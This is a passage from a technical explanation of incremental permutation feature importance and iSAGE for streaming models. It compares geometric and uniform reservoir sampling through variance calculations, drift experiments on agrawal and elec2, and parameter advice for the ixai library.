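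The extra time at the seven points is close to a straight line, about 0.104 · d + 0.62, with an R² of 0.966. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to d + 1, which would give an intercept no larger than the slope, so something else must add time when d is small. The forests also grow differently on each dataset. On *insects*, the extra time is 25% above the line.

These figures may overstate the running time of the basic method. Fumagalli and colleagues write that all their experiments average ten realisations of the sampler, which would mean ten altered inputs per feature at each step. They give no separate number for the running-time study.

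### Comparison with batch permutation importance

Fumagalli and colleagues checked whether iPFI approximates the ordinary method, using five models that they trained in advance and kept fixed. They computed batch permutation importance from ten shuffles of each full dataset, then presented the same data to iPFI as a stream, in ten random orders. They scaled both sets of scores to between 0 and 1 and summed the absolute differences over all features. The table shows the median of this sum, with the interquartile range in brackets.

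| Dataset | Model | Uniform sampling | Geometric sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *agrawal* | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.011 (0.006) | 0.010 (0.006) |
| *elec2* | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.038 (0.012) | 0.037 (0.011) |
| *adult* | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.126 (0.040) | 0.114 (0.025) |
| *bank* | Neural network | 0.126 (0.024) | 0.132 (0.013) |
| *bike* | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.022 (0.005) | 0.019 (0.008) |

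Geometric sampling has the lower median on four datasets and uniform sampling on *bank*, but every gap is smaller than the interquartile range of either method. The errors are also small, since even the largest sum, 0.132 on *bank*, is about 0.008 for each of the 16 features. The theory predicts similar results from the two schemes on data without drift, where they have the same bias and differ only in how much the estimates vary.

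The design of the test makes agreement easier in two ways. Scaling the scores cancels any error that affects all features in the same proportion, including the bias from starting at zero. Shuffling the observations removes the similarity between neighbours, which matters for *elec2*, a series of prices over time. The results therefore support the relative sizes of the scores on shuffled data, but provide little evidence about their absolute sizes on a stream in its natural order.

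In the batch method, a random shuffle leaves, on average, one of the N values in its original place. Fumagalli and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the score by N/(N − 1). They prove that the corrected score has the same expected value as an average over all N(N − 1) pairs of different observations, a quantity that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied in 2019 under the name model reliance. iPFI doesn't need this correction because it never draws the new observation as its own replacement.

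### A general update rule and partial dependence

Very little in the update is specific to permutation importance. In 2024, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, wrote it in a general form:

φ_t = (1 − α) · φ_(t−1) + α · λ(f_t, x_t, y_t, P_t)

Here P_t is a set of altered inputs that combine the new observation with stored data, and λ is the quantity each method computes from them. For iPFI, λ is the rise in loss, and for incremental SAGE it is the fall in loss credited to a feature. The rule applies to any explanation that is an average over observations, and the paper suggests extending it to scores for interactions between features. The paper names geometric sampling as a way to maintain the stored data. It reports no new experiments.

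The rule also covers incremental partial dependence plots, or iPDP. A partial dependence plot shows a model's average prediction as one feature varies, which is the restricted model when only that feature is known. At each step, iPDP sets the feature to each of several grid points, takes all the other values from the new observation, runs the model and smooths the resulting curve. It therefore needs no reservoir to supply values for the removed features.

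The method needs stored observations to decide where the grid should lie. If wages rise, a grid built on old salaries no longer covers new applicants. Muschalik and colleagues take the range either from the minimum and maximum of a recent window or from quantiles of a modified geometric reservoir. The modified reservoir keeps its contents sorted and skips some observations, much as one with Aggarwal's entry probability does. The method then smooths the grid points with the same α as the predictions. This smoothing is exact on average for a fixed model that is close to linear over the values each grid point has taken, but it can distort a sharply curved effect while the range is moving.

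With a fixed neural network for California house prices, the incremental curve for longitude was almost identical to the ordinary one after the same number of model evaluations. Muschalik and colleagues also built an artificial stream in which, after 20,000 observations, the first feature's typical value rises from 100 to 200 and its effect turns from positive to negative. The iPFI scores also changed, but only the curves showed the new range and the reversed direction. On *elec2*, the price in the neighbouring state of Victoria had no effect for about the first 22,000 observations, when its recorded value was always zero. Its effect then became U-shaped, and later closer to a straight line. With 20 grid points, computing such curves for all eight features of *elec2* would take 160 model evaluations per observation, compared with nine for iPFI.

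## How much the estimate varies

After the starting bias is gone, an iPFI score still contains random error. Some comes from the data, because another stretch of the same stream would contain different observations. The rest comes from the method's random choices, because a second run on the same data would draw different replacement observations and overwrite different slots. The variance of the estimate measures how widely it spreads around its mean due to both sources.

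### The published theorem

Fumagalli and colleagues prove limits on this variance for a fixed model and independent observations from one distribution. Late in the stream, the variance is

- O(α) + O(p) with geometric sampling
- O(−α log α) with uniform sampling

O(α) means at most a constant times α when α is small. The constant is proportional to σ², the variance of a single difference λ. The paper states the result as the variance of the estimate's limit as t grows. With a fixed α, the estimate does not converge, so the bound describes how much it keeps fluctuating.

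Taken at face value, the theorem favours uniform sampling. The bound for uniform sampling shrinks towards zero as α does, though slightly more slowly than α. The bound for geometric sampling has a floor, because with 100 slots p stays at 0.01 however small α is, and only a larger reservoir lowers p.

The theorem applies to the expected iPFI, the average of the estimate over all possible draws with the data held fixed, and not to a single run. The paper uses this average because a single run is hard to analyse, since it depends heavily on which observations it draws. A user has only one run, or a few, and a single run varies more than the average because it also contains the noise of its own draws.

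The average depends only on the probability of each draw taken separately, so the proof can treat draws at different times as independent. Draws from a shared reservoir are actually dependent, which affects the estimate from a single run.

### Which terms share an observation

The estimate is a weighted sum of differences, and each difference uses a new observation s and a replacement observation r. If two differences have no observation in common, they are independent, so their covariance is zero. The proof therefore only has to count overlapping pairs. The table gives an example of each kind, writing a difference as (new, replacement).

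| Shared observation | Example | Limit on the contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (500, 430) and (500, 430) | σ² · α/(2 − α) |
| The new observation | (500, 430) and (500, 470) | σ² · α/(2 − α) |
| New in one, replacement in the other | (500, 430) and (520, 500) | 2σ² · α/(2 − α) |
| The replacement | (500, 430) and (520, 430) | Depends on the sampling scheme |

The second row arises only because the theorem averages over draws, which pairs each new observation with many replacements. The factor α/(2 − α) is the sum of the squared smoothing weights. With α = 2/(N + 1), it equals 1/N, so exponential smoothing is as noisy as a plain average over N observations. For α = 0.001, the factor is 1/1,999, or about 0.0005.

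The first three rows add up to 4σ² · α/(2 − α), which is the O(α) part of the theorem. They stay small because the estimate gives each new observation only a small weight. A shared replacement could cause a larger error. If one unusual salary replaced the salaries of hundreds of applicants, it would push hundreds of differences in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the error.

### The collision probability

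The collision probability is the chance that two draws pick the same past observation as a replacement. In the proof, the two draws are independent and follow the same probabilities, as if they came from two separately run reservoirs at the same time. The collision probability is therefore the sum of the squared drawing probabilities.

Under uniform sampling, each of the s past observations has probability 1/s, so the sum is s · (1/s)² = 1/s. For geometric sampling it is

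p/(2 − p) · [ 1 + (1 − p)^(2(s−t0)+1) ]

In the three-slot example from earlier, the probabilities at time 5 were 9/27, 6/27 and three times 4/27. Their squares sum to 165/729, or 0.226, and the formula gives the same number. At the first draw the collision probability is p = 1/L, since all L stored observations are equally likely. It then falls to

p/(2 − p) = 1/(2L − 1)

With 100 slots, two draws from the same reservoir at the same time pick the same observation with probability 1/100. If the draws come from two separately run reservoirs, the probability drops to 1/199, the same as for two draws from a list of 199 equally likely observations.

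### Why the O(p) term is too large

For a shared replacement r, the proof needs the chance that the draw at time s′ and the draw at a later time s both pick r. By the later time, r may have been overwritten. Its probability has shrunk by a factor of 1 − p for every step in between:

P(s, r) = (1 − p)^(s−s′) · P(s′, r)

The proof drops the factor (1 − p)^(s−s′), using only the fact that the later probability is no larger than the earlier one. The resulting bound is valid but loose. With 100 slots, the dropped factor for two draws 1,000 steps apart is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, but the bound treats them as if they were as likely to collide as two simultaneous draws.

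Keeping the factor gives a much smaller result. This calculation goes beyond the paper but uses only its formulas. With q = (1 − α)(1 − p), the sum over all pairs with a shared replacement becomes

2 · p/(2 − p) · α/(2 − α) · q/(1 − q) ≈ αp / (2(α + p))

times the covariance of two differences that share a replacement, which is at most σ². For α = 0.001 and L = 100, the factor is 0.00045. The published argument gives 0.0050, about eleven times as much. The last line of the published proof is looser still, at 0.0101, apparently because it caps the collision probability near its value at the first draw.

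The new expression is always below α/2, whatever the size of the reservoir, so the variance with geometric sampling is O(α) and no longer has a floor. This changes the advice on reservoir size, because going from 50 to 2,000 slots would cut the published reservoir term by a factor of 40 but cuts the recalculated one by a factor of less than 3 at α = 0.001. That fits the paper's *elec2* results, where reservoir size had no large effect on the scores.

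The bound for uniform sampling is also loose. A difference of age a was computed at time t − a, when the collision probability was 1/(t − a). For ages below t/2, the proof replaces this probability with the larger 1/a, and summing 1/a produces the logarithm. But for those ages 1/(t − a) is at most 2/t, which tends to zero as the stream grows. With the whole history available, uniform sampling is therefore also O(α), and the contribution from shared replacements tends to zero.

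### A single run with one reservoir

In a real run, all draws come from one reservoir. Suppose the draw at time s′ picks observation r. For the draw at time s to pick it again, r has to survive s − s′ overwritings, and the draw then has to hit its slot. The probability is

p(1 − p)^(s−s′)

With separate reservoirs, the corresponding probability was p/(2 − p) times the same power, which is almost exactly half. One reservoir makes collisions more likely because an observation that has just served as a replacement is certainly in it, whereas a second reservoir may have lost that observation already. The reservoir term doubles to

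αp/(α + p) = 1/(L + 1/α)

approximately. With 100 slots and α = 0.001, this is 1/1,100, or 0.0009. It is as if the replacement values came from a fixed list of 1,100 observations, although the reservoir never holds more than 100. The contents turn over many times while the smoothing average is forming, so a small reservoir supplies many different replacements in the long run.

Vitter's reservoir lacks this advantage. After 100,000 observations, a stored observation has a 99% chance of still being in the reservoir after the next 1,000. Two draws within the memory of the smoothing average therefore pick the same stored observation with a probability close to 1/L, however far apart they are, so the reservoir term stays near 0.01 with 100 slots. Lowering α does not help, because more averaging over the same 100 replacements only brings the score closer to the average for those 100. Vitter's reservoir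 would need about 1,100 slots to match the geometric reservoir.

The next table gives the reservoir term for α = 0.001 and L = 100, assuming independent observations, a fixed model and one draw per step. The contribution to the variance is the last column multiplied by the covariance of two differences that share a replacement.

| Source of replacements | Chance that draws k steps apart collide | Reservoir term |
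|---|---|---|
| Geometric, published bound | 1/(2L − 1) | 0.0050 |
| Geometric, averaged over all draws | (1 − p)^k/(2L − 1) | 0.00045 |
| Geometric, one run | (1 − p)^k/L | 0.0009 |
| Vitter's reservoir, one run, late in the stream | About 1/L | 0.01 |
| Entire history, after 100,000 observations | About 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The published theorem does not distinguish between the last two rows, because the averaged estimate depends only on each past observation's chance of being drawn, which is the same for Vitter's reservoir as for the entire history. Uniform sampling is less noisy than geometric sampling if a program can store every observation, but noisier if both methods use a reservoir of the same small size.

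### Noise in a fixed setting

Fumagalli and colleagues say that uniform sampling may still be preferable where the features do not drift. But for a small reservoir, the calculation suggests that geometric sampling gives a less noisy estimate.

This matters in practice because ixai's static defaults combine equal weights with a uniform reservoir of 100 observations, while the theorem assumes the full history. With equal weights over n observations, the reservoir term for Vitter's method tends to 1/(2L), where L is the number of slots, because the reservoir held somewhat different observations during the early part of the average. With 100 slots, the term stays at about 0.005 even after a million observations. With a geometric reservoir and equal weights, the term is about 2/n, so it approaches zero as n grows.

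Users can pass the geometric reservoir to the program themselves or ask for a larger uniform one. The geometric reservoir still makes scores too low on streams where neighbouring observations resemble each other. It doesn't have this effect on shuffled or independent data, where it looks like the better choice.

### Two features in numbers

How much this matters depends on the feature. In the example where the target and the prediction both equal x1 + 2·x2, suppose the loss is squared error and the features are normally distributed. The difference for x1 is then the squared gap between its value and the replacement. An extreme value of x1 produces large differences both when it is new and when it replaces another value.

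Salary in the *agrawal* rule behaves differently. For a perfect model, the difference is 1 if the new salary changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Which salary is used as the replacement has little influence on how often the decision changes. A salary that isn't approved for any age group changes the decision for 38% of applicants, and one that is approved for two of the three age groups changes it for 54%.

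| | x1 | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| True importance | 2 | 0.473 |
| Variance of one difference (σ²) | 8 | 0.249 |
| Covariance, same new observation | 2 | 0.0126 |
| Covariance, same replacement | 2 | 0.0035 |
| Covariance, new in one and replacement in the other | 2 | 0.0035 |

The proof replaces every covariance with σ². For salary, this overstates the effect of a shared replacement about 70-fold, in addition to the error from the dropped factor.

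In a single run with α = 0.001 and 100 slots, the variance of the x1 score is 0.0076, which gives a standard deviation of 0.087 on a score of 2. The differences themselves contribute 0.0005 · 8 to the variance, shared replacements contribute 0.0009 · 2, and new observations that later become replacements contribute another 0.0009 · 2. For salary, the standard deviation is 0.011 on a score of 0.473, and overlaps between different steps account for only 5% of the variance.

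At α = 0.01, the most reactive value in the recommended range, the standard deviation for x1 rises to 0.25, which is 12% of the score. Changing α affects the standard deviation much more than any plausible change to the reservoir.

The averaged estimate can be compared directly with the theorem. The paper uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance of an error larger than ε is at most the variance divided by ε². For x1, the published bound with a reservoir term of 0.0050 limits the chance of an error above 0.5 to 22%, while the recalculated variance limits it to 1.5%. Batch permutation importance computed from all pairs among 1,999 observations would have a standard deviation of 0.063 here, compared with 0.061 for the averaged iPFI estimate. So the incremental method is essentially as precise as a batch of equivalent size, provided the noise of the draws is averaged out.

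Users normally do not know these covariances, but ixai tracks the squared gap between each new difference and the current score, which estimates σ². Multiplying this estimate by α/(2 − α) and taking the square root gives a rough standard error. For salary it would be 0.0112, compared with a true value of 0.0114. For x1 it would be too low, at 0.063 compared with 0.087, because the calculation ignores the covariances between steps.

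The errors also persist across steps. Scores k steps apart have a correlation of roughly (1 − α)^k, which takes 693 steps to fall by half when α = 0.001. On a plot, the noise appears as slow waves rather than a jagged line, and a wave lasting several hundred steps is easy to mistake for a change in the model.

### Averaging several runs

A user who wants less noise without slower reactions can average over more draws. They can run the whole procedure several times in parallel, each time with its own reservoir, or make several inner draws at each step from a single reservoir. Both options need the same number of model evaluations, apart from the loss on the unaltered observation, which parallel runs can share.

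The table gives the standard deviation as a share of the true score, for α = 0.001 and 100 slots per reservoir. The figures for Vitter's method apply late in a long stream.

| Draws | x1, geometric | x1, Vitter | Salary, geometric | Salary, Vitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, one draw per step | 4.4% | 7.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Ten draws per step, one reservoir | 3.5% | 7.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Ten runs, separate reservoirs | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
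| All possible draws | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The gains from averaging over more draws level off, because averaging doesn't remove the noise that comes from the new observations. Taking the ten draws from ten separate reservoirs instead of one makes little difference with geometric sampling, but it makes a large difference for x1 with Vitter's method. Ten draws from the same stale reservoir all share its error, while the errors of ten separate reservoirs differ and partly cancel, much as they would in a single reservoir of 1,000.

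Ten draws take a lot of computation for how much they reduce the noise on a feature like x1. On *elec2*, they would raise the number of model evaluations per observation from 9 to 81. Halving α to 0.0005 would lower the x1 figure to 3.1% without adding evaluations, but the score would take twice as long to follow a change. For salary, where most of the noise comes from the draws, halving α only lowers the figure to 1.7%, and ten draws lower it further.

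The ten realisations that the iPFI paper averages in its experiments probably come from ten separate reservoirs, because the paper describes averaging as "multiple separate runs in parallel" and each run of its algorithm updates its own sampler. The ixai library instead keeps one store per explainer and updates it once per step, however many inner draws the user requests (five in the introductory example). The paper does not specify which arrangement produced its results, or whether its uniform sampling drew on the full history or a fixed reservoir.

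This leaves some doubt about the published comparison of the two schemes on fixed models, where neither did better. If uniform sampling had used one small Vitter reservoir for all ten draws, its scores should have varied more from one ordering of the data to the next. The reported interquartile ranges are wider for uniform sampling on three datasets, the same on one and narrower on one, but ten orderings per dataset are too few to show whether it used a shared reservoir. Either way, those results come from ten draws per step, so a user who keeps the library's default of one should expect more scatter.

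### Learning models and dependent observations

A second variance theorem covers a model that changes. It keeps the same orders, O(α) + O(p) and O(−α log α), but replaces σ² with an upper bound on the covariance between any two differences since the first draw. Like δ in the earlier bias bound, this bound must also hold for the barely trained early models. The dropped factor can also be restored here, because the drawing probabilities don't depend on the model.

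The proof of this extension still treats differences as independent if they share no observation. But an incremental model learns from the stream, so the models at two times share most of their training data, and an unlucky stretch of data can shift both. The theorem holds for a sequence of models fixed in advance, but it omits the variation that comes from training when the model learns from the same stream.

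Dependence between observations is probably the larger problem in practice. If values of x1 that are a steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^a, their squares have a correlation of 0.81^a, and the part of the variance due to new observations becomes about 9.5 times as large. For that part, a window of 1,999 steps is only as informative as 210 independent observations. Household electricity use or market prices can easily be this strongly correlated over time, and on such streams the standard errors above are too small.

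## What happens when the data change

The noise calculations assumed that the features keep the same distribution. After a feature drift, the reservoir still contains observations from before the change. The method inserts their values into new observations and runs the current model on the result, even though those values may no longer occur in the stream. These outdated replacements cause a systematic error that averaging over more draws does not remove.

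In the example where the target and the prediction both equal x1 + 2·x2, suppose the mean of x1 jumps from 0 to 3 while its variance stays at 1. The model still predicts perfectly, and the true importance of x1 is still 2. But an outdated replacement value is on average 3 lower than a current value, which adds 3² = 9 to the expected squared error. If every stored observation came from before the jump, x1 would get a score of 11.

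Outdated replacements can also make a score too low. Suppose wages rise until every new salary is higher than every old one, and the lender raises its threshold to match. A model that has learned the new threshold refuses any applicant whose salary is replaced with an old one. If the lender approves 20% of applicants, an old salary changes the decision for 20% of them, whereas a current one would change it for 2 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 32%. If it approves 80%, the figures are 80% and 32%, so the score is too high. If it approves 50%, both figures are 50% and there is no error.

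Old parts of the model can add to the problem. A decision tree may keep a split from before the drift that sends every current observation to the same side. An outdated replacement value can go to the other side, where predictions still reflect the old data, so the importance score includes the effect of a split that no longer affects any real prediction. Fumagalli and colleagues describe outdated replacements as lying outside the current data manifold, the region where real observations now fall.

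### How long outdated observations remain

When a drift occurs, everything in the reservoir is outdated. With geometric sampling, each later step overwrites a given slot with probability p, so the expected outdated share after Δ steps is (1 − p)^Δ. With uniform sampling, if the drift occurs after D observations, this share is D/(D + Δ), whether the program stores the whole history or uses Vitter's reservoir.

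| Steps after the drift | Geometric, 100 slots | Geometric, 2,000 slots | Uniform, drift after 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 8% | 67% |

With geometric sampling and 100 slots, the outdated share falls below 5% after 299 steps. Uniform sampling would need 190,000 steps to reach 5% in this case, and longer if the drift came later. In the x1 example, the expected difference 500 steps after the drift is 2.06 with geometric sampling and 100 slots, and 10.57 with uniform sampling.

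### The drift experiments

Fumagalli and colleagues tested both sampling schemes on adaptive random forests of 50 trees that kept learning from the stream. They used the *agrawal* loan data, the electricity prices in *elec2*, and *stagger*, an artificial stream that describes objects by shape, size and colour.

They created function drift by changing the rule that generates the target, for example from a loan rule based on salary and age to one based on education and age. They created feature drift by swapping columns. In *agrawal*, they swapped the two features the rule used, education and age, with two it did not use, car and salary. In *elec2*, they swapped the most important feature with a random one.

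For comparison, they recomputed ordinary permutation importance at fixed intervals, using ten shuffles each time. They measured error with the same sum of scaled differences as in their test on fixed models. The table gives the median error after each feature drift, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

| Stream and drift | α | Uniform sampling | Geometric sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *elec2*, sudden | 0.001 | 0.353 (0.311–0.378) | 0.037 (0.036–0.057) |
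| *elec2*, gradual | 0.001 | 0.321 (0.283–0.372) | 0.037 (0.028–0.041) |
| *agrawal*, sudden | 0.001 | 0.087 (0.043–0.220) | 0.047 (0.008–0.125) |
| *agrawal*, sudden | 0.01 | 0.046 (0.030–0.067) | 0.043 (0.032–0.046) |

### Why the gap is large on elec2

Before the sudden drift on *elec2*, the median errors were similar, at 0.041 with uniform and 0.037 with geometric sampling. Afterwards, the uniform error was almost nine times as large, while the geometric error was unchanged. The drift came after 20,000 of the 45,312 observations, so 44% of uniform draws at the end of the stream still came from before the drift. If the geometric reservoir had about 100 slots, it would have replaced nearly all its outdated observations within a few hundred steps.

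The gradual drift produced almost the same result. The error of uniform sampling was slightly lower under this drift, possibly because old values remain partly valid during the transition, but the difference is small compared with the spread between intervals.

Part of the gap may come from a natural feature drift in *elec2* rather than from the induced swap. Muschalik and colleagues note that the price in Victoria is recorded as zero for roughly the first 20,000 observations. The swap came at about the time real Victorian prices began, and from then on uniform sampling also replaced many of these prices with outdated zeros. A test with the natural drift alone would show how much each change contributed. Either way, the result favours geometric sampling, since both changes are feature drifts.

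### Why it is smaller on agrawal

The *agrawal* result is less clear. At α = 0.001, the median error is almost twice as large with uniform sampling, but the quartile ranges overlap widely.

The loan rule may explain part of this. It approves applicants under 40 with education level 0 or 1, those from 40 to 59 with levels 1 to 3, and those 60 or over with levels 2 to 4. If the experiment swapped age with salary, any outdated value in the column that now holds ages is a salary of at least 20,000, which a decision tree treats like any age above 60. Replacing an applicant's age with such a salary changes a perfect model's decision for 46.7% of applicants, compared with 44.4% when the replacement is a random current age. Even if every replacement were outdated, the score for age would be only 5% too high.

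At α = 0.01, random error probably hides most of what remains. The standard deviation of a score grows roughly with the square root of α, so raising α tenfold should multiply it by about 3.2. The errors before the drift fit this prediction. They grow by a factor of 3.4 with both methods, from 0.021 to 0.072 with uniform sampling and from 0.023 to 0.079 with geometric sampling.

The error of uniform sampling after the drift falls from 0.087 to 0.046 when α rises, and noise does not explain the drop. With the lower α, the average changes more slowly, so it probably still includes differences from just after the drift, when almost all uniform replacements were outdated and the forest was still adapting. The higher α removes those differences sooner.

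### Function drift

Old observations remain valid replacements after a function drift, so the two schemes should differ only in noise. The median errors after the drift are consistent with this.

| Stream and drift | Uniform, α = 0.001 | Geometric, α = 0.001 | Uniform, α = 0.01 | Geometric, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *agrawal*, first rule change, after 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
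| *agrawal*, second, after 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.074 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| *agrawal*, second, after 5,000 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.069 |
| *agrawal*, second, after 15,000 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.095 | 0.077 |
| *agrawal*, third, after 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| *stagger*, after 5,000 | 0.132 | 0.131 | – | – |

At α = 0.001, the schemes never differ by more than 0.003. At α = 0.01, uniform sampling has the lower median in four of the five tests. Before the drift, however, geometric sampling had the lower median in four of the same five tests, so neither scheme is consistently better.

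The smoothing parameter matters much more here. The drift came after 15,000 observations, leaving only 5,000 in the stream. At α = 0.001, differences from before a drift carry more than 5% of the weight for 2,994 steps, so most of the remaining intervals compare a partly outdated score with a current one. Raising α to 0.01 shortens this period to 298 steps and reduces the geometric error from 0.246 to 0.077. However, it also adds noise in stable periods, and the error before the drift rises from 0.061 to 0.128 in the same test.

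### How reliable the reference values are

All these errors measure disagreement with the interval calculation, which Fumagalli and colleagues call "ground-truth" in quotation marks and which has errors of its own. An interval that includes a drift mixes observations from before and after it. The model changes with every observation, but there are no reference values between calculations. The interval calculation also uses no more model evaluations than iPFI, so its values contain noise too.

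The reference takes its replacement values from the current interval, so it resembles geometric sampling more than uniform sampling. This seems justified if the aim is to measure importance for the current population. But comparing geometric sampling with the reference cannot reveal errors they share, such as scores that are too low because neighbouring observations are similar.

Muschalik and colleagues point out that nobody has defined the correct explanation for a real stream with hidden drift, and that recomputing an explanation after every model update takes too much computation. They therefore also tested iSAGE on an artificial stream with precomputed reference values.

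On *agrawal*, the known loan rule gives exact reference values for feature importance in a perfect model. But the forest also relied on commission, which depends on salary but is not in the rule, so scores that matched the rule would have been wrong for the forest.

The reference is good enough to establish the *elec2* result, where the two quartile ranges are far apart, but too rough to settle the small differences on *agrawal*.

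### Reservoir size after a drift

Fumagalli and colleagues report that reservoir sizes between 50 and 2,000 made little difference. Like their advice on α, this result is based on single runs on *elec2* and on one feature, the New South Wales price. They mention no induced drift in this test, and the natural drift affects the Victoria price, which is not used in the replacement values for the New South Wales price. The test therefore does not show how a large reservoir behaves after its stored values for a feature become outdated.

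The drawing probabilities allow a direct calculation. At time Δ after a feature drift, the estimate contains three kinds of differences: those from before the drift, those that combine a new observation with an outdated replacement, and those in which both are current. With one draw per step, the weight of the mixed differences is

α / (p − α) · [ (1 − α)^Δ − (1 − p)^Δ ]

If p = α, it is αΔ(1 − α)^(Δ−1). The table shows how the total weight is split 1,000 steps after a drift when α = 0.001.

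| Source of replacements | Before the drift | New observation, outdated replacement | Both current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 50 slots | 37% | 2% | 61% |
| Geometric, 100 slots | 37% | 4% | 59% |
| Geometric, 500 slots | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Geometric, 1,000 slots | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Geometric, 2,000 slots | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Uniform, drift after 10,000 observations | 37% | 60% | 3% |

A reservoir of 2,000 slots therefore puts almost as much weight on mixed differences as uniform sampling does. In the example where the mean of x1 rises by 3, the true importance is still 2, but the expected score at this point is 2.4 with 100 slots, 6.3 with 2,000 and 7.4 with uniform sampling.

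A higher α concentrates this error into a shorter period without changing its total. After a drift, a geometric reservoir supplies L outdated replacements on average, and the weights on each resulting difference sum to 1 over time. With 100 slots and α = 0.001, the expected score for x1 peaks at 2.7 about 255 steps after the drift. With α = 0.01, it peaks at 5.3 after about 100 steps and falls to 2.3 by step 500. Someone watching the scores could easily mistake this peak for a change in the model.

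### Choosing L and α

For iPFI, it is best to choose α first, because it determines how quickly the score follows changes in the model. Within the recommended range of 0.001 to 0.01, the lower end suits streams that stay stable for many thousands of observations. The higher end suits streams that change every few hundred or few thousand observations, if the user can accept about three times as much noise.

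The reservoir size is a compromise between old and recent replacements. The next table uses α = 0.001 and the score for x1. The noise column assumes independent observations, and the shortfall column assumes that values a steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^a. The last column gives the highest weight that mixed differences reach after a feature drift.

| Slots (L) | Noise, as a share of the score | Shortfall from similar neighbours | Peak weight on mixed differences |
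|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4% | 15% | 4% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 8% | 8% |
| 500 | 4.1% | 1.8% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.9% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 3.7% | 0.4% | 50% |

Reducing noise is a weak reason to choose a large reservoir, since 2,000 slots lower it only from 4.4% to 3.7%. A better reason is that neighbouring observations are similar. If they resemble each other over tens of steps and the features rarely drift, 500 slots may be preferable to 100. Otherwise, 50 to 100 slots seem sufficient.

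The peak weight depends almost entirely on the product of L and α. It is about 8% when the product is 0.1, as with the defaults in ixai, and 37% when the product is 1. At α = 0.01, keeping the product at 0.1 would allow only ten slots, which would make the score 47% too low on the correlated stream. It therefore seems better to keep 50 to 100 slots and to distrust sudden peaks in the first few hundred steps after a change. A sliding window with the same number of slots would supply about half as many outdated replacements in total, but it would worsen the problem of similar neighbours.

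In a dynamic setting, the base class in the ixai code fills in the default for a missing α but then runs its range check on the original, missing value, which causes an error. Setting α explicitly avoids this. The library also offers a confidence bound around each score, whose bias term shrinks as the total number of observations grows. This term does not increase again after a drift, so the bound can be too narrow when the score is least reliable.

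### When uniform sampling is the better choice

Uniform sampling is still better when the features do not drift, if the program can draw from the full history or a large reservoir. Fumagalli and colleagues give the example of progressive data science, where a program works through a large fixed dataset in parts and updates its results as it goes. The same applies to streams where only the function changes.

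Uniform sampling also suits some streams whose features change in a regular cycle. If electricity demand rises each winter and falls each summer, an analyst who uses a reservoir of recent observations measures importance against the current season. A uniform sample over several years covers the whole cycle, which the analyst may want when comparing models over the long term.

A program could also use uniform sampling and empty the store whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. This would combine varied replacements in stable periods with a quick recovery after a drift, but the published experiments do not include it. In the example where the mean of x1 rises, the model's predictions remain perfect, so a detector that monitors prediction errors would not raise an alarm, and the program would need one that monitors the features. A geometric reservoir discards the old values without having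 to detect the change.

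## Shapley-based importance from the same reservoir

iSAGE takes its replacement values from the same kind of reservoir as iPFI, but it estimates SAGE values, so it averages the model's predictions before it computes the loss. With few draws, this makes the scores wrong on average as well as noisy.

### One step of iSAGE

When observation x_t arrives with its target y_t, the algorithm of Muschalik and colleagues runs one round of the sampling algorithm for SAGE. It reveals the features in a random order, averages m model outputs for each coalition and credits each fall in loss to the feature just revealed. It differs from the batch version in three ways:

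- The loss with no feature known is the loss of predicting a running mean of the model's outputs, which the algorithm first updates with f_t(x_t).
- The m replacement observations for each coalition come from the reservoir.
- Each feature's score moves towards its new credit Δ_t(i) by the same smoothing rule as in iPFI, whereas the batch version weights all credits equally.

As with iPFI, the reservoir update comes last in ixai's *Source code for explainer.sage.incremental*.

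This example uses the earlier setup, in which the target and the prediction both equal x1 + 2·x2, with squared loss. An observation arrives with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so its target is 3. The running mean is 0, the random order puts x2 first, and m is 2. The two replacement observations have x1 values of 0.5 and −1.5.

| Known features | Model outputs | Prediction | Loss | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
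| None | – | 0 | 9 | – |
| x2 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 to x2 |
| x1 and x2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 to x1 |

If the scores were 0.90 for x1 and 4.00 for x2, and α is 0.01, they rise to 0.9135 and 4.0275.

Each step follows one order, so it visits only d of the coalitions that contain at least one feature. With the nine features of *agrawal*, that is 9 out of 511. Later steps visit the other coalitions. Nine features have 362,880 possible orders, far more than the smoothing average covers. Because every order is equally likely at each step, sampling them adds noise but no bias.

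### The running mean and the sum of the credits

The two credits in the table add up to 9, which is the fall in loss from no features to all of them. This happens at every step, because each loss in between counts once as the end of one credit and once as the start of the next, and so cancels. What remains is

Σ Δ_t(i) = ℓ(mean prediction, y_t) − ℓ(f_t(x_t), y_t)

The smoothed scores therefore add up to the smoothed improvement over the mean prediction, which ixai reports as the "explained loss". Checking that the two numbers agree is a weak test, because the sum stays correct even if every loss in between is wrong.

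This sum is meaningful because iSAGE uses the running mean of the predictions for the empty coalition. If it instead averaged m outputs for randomly drawn inputs, as it does for other coalitions, the starting loss would depend on a handful of draws. The running mean needs no extra model evaluation, since the algorithm already computes f_t(x_t), and with α = 0.001 it is as precise as an average of 1,999 predictions. However, it includes a small part of the current prediction, because the algorithm updates the mean before computing the loss. For a perfect model and squared loss, this makes the starting loss 0.15% too low at α = 0.001 and 1.5% too low at α = 0.01.

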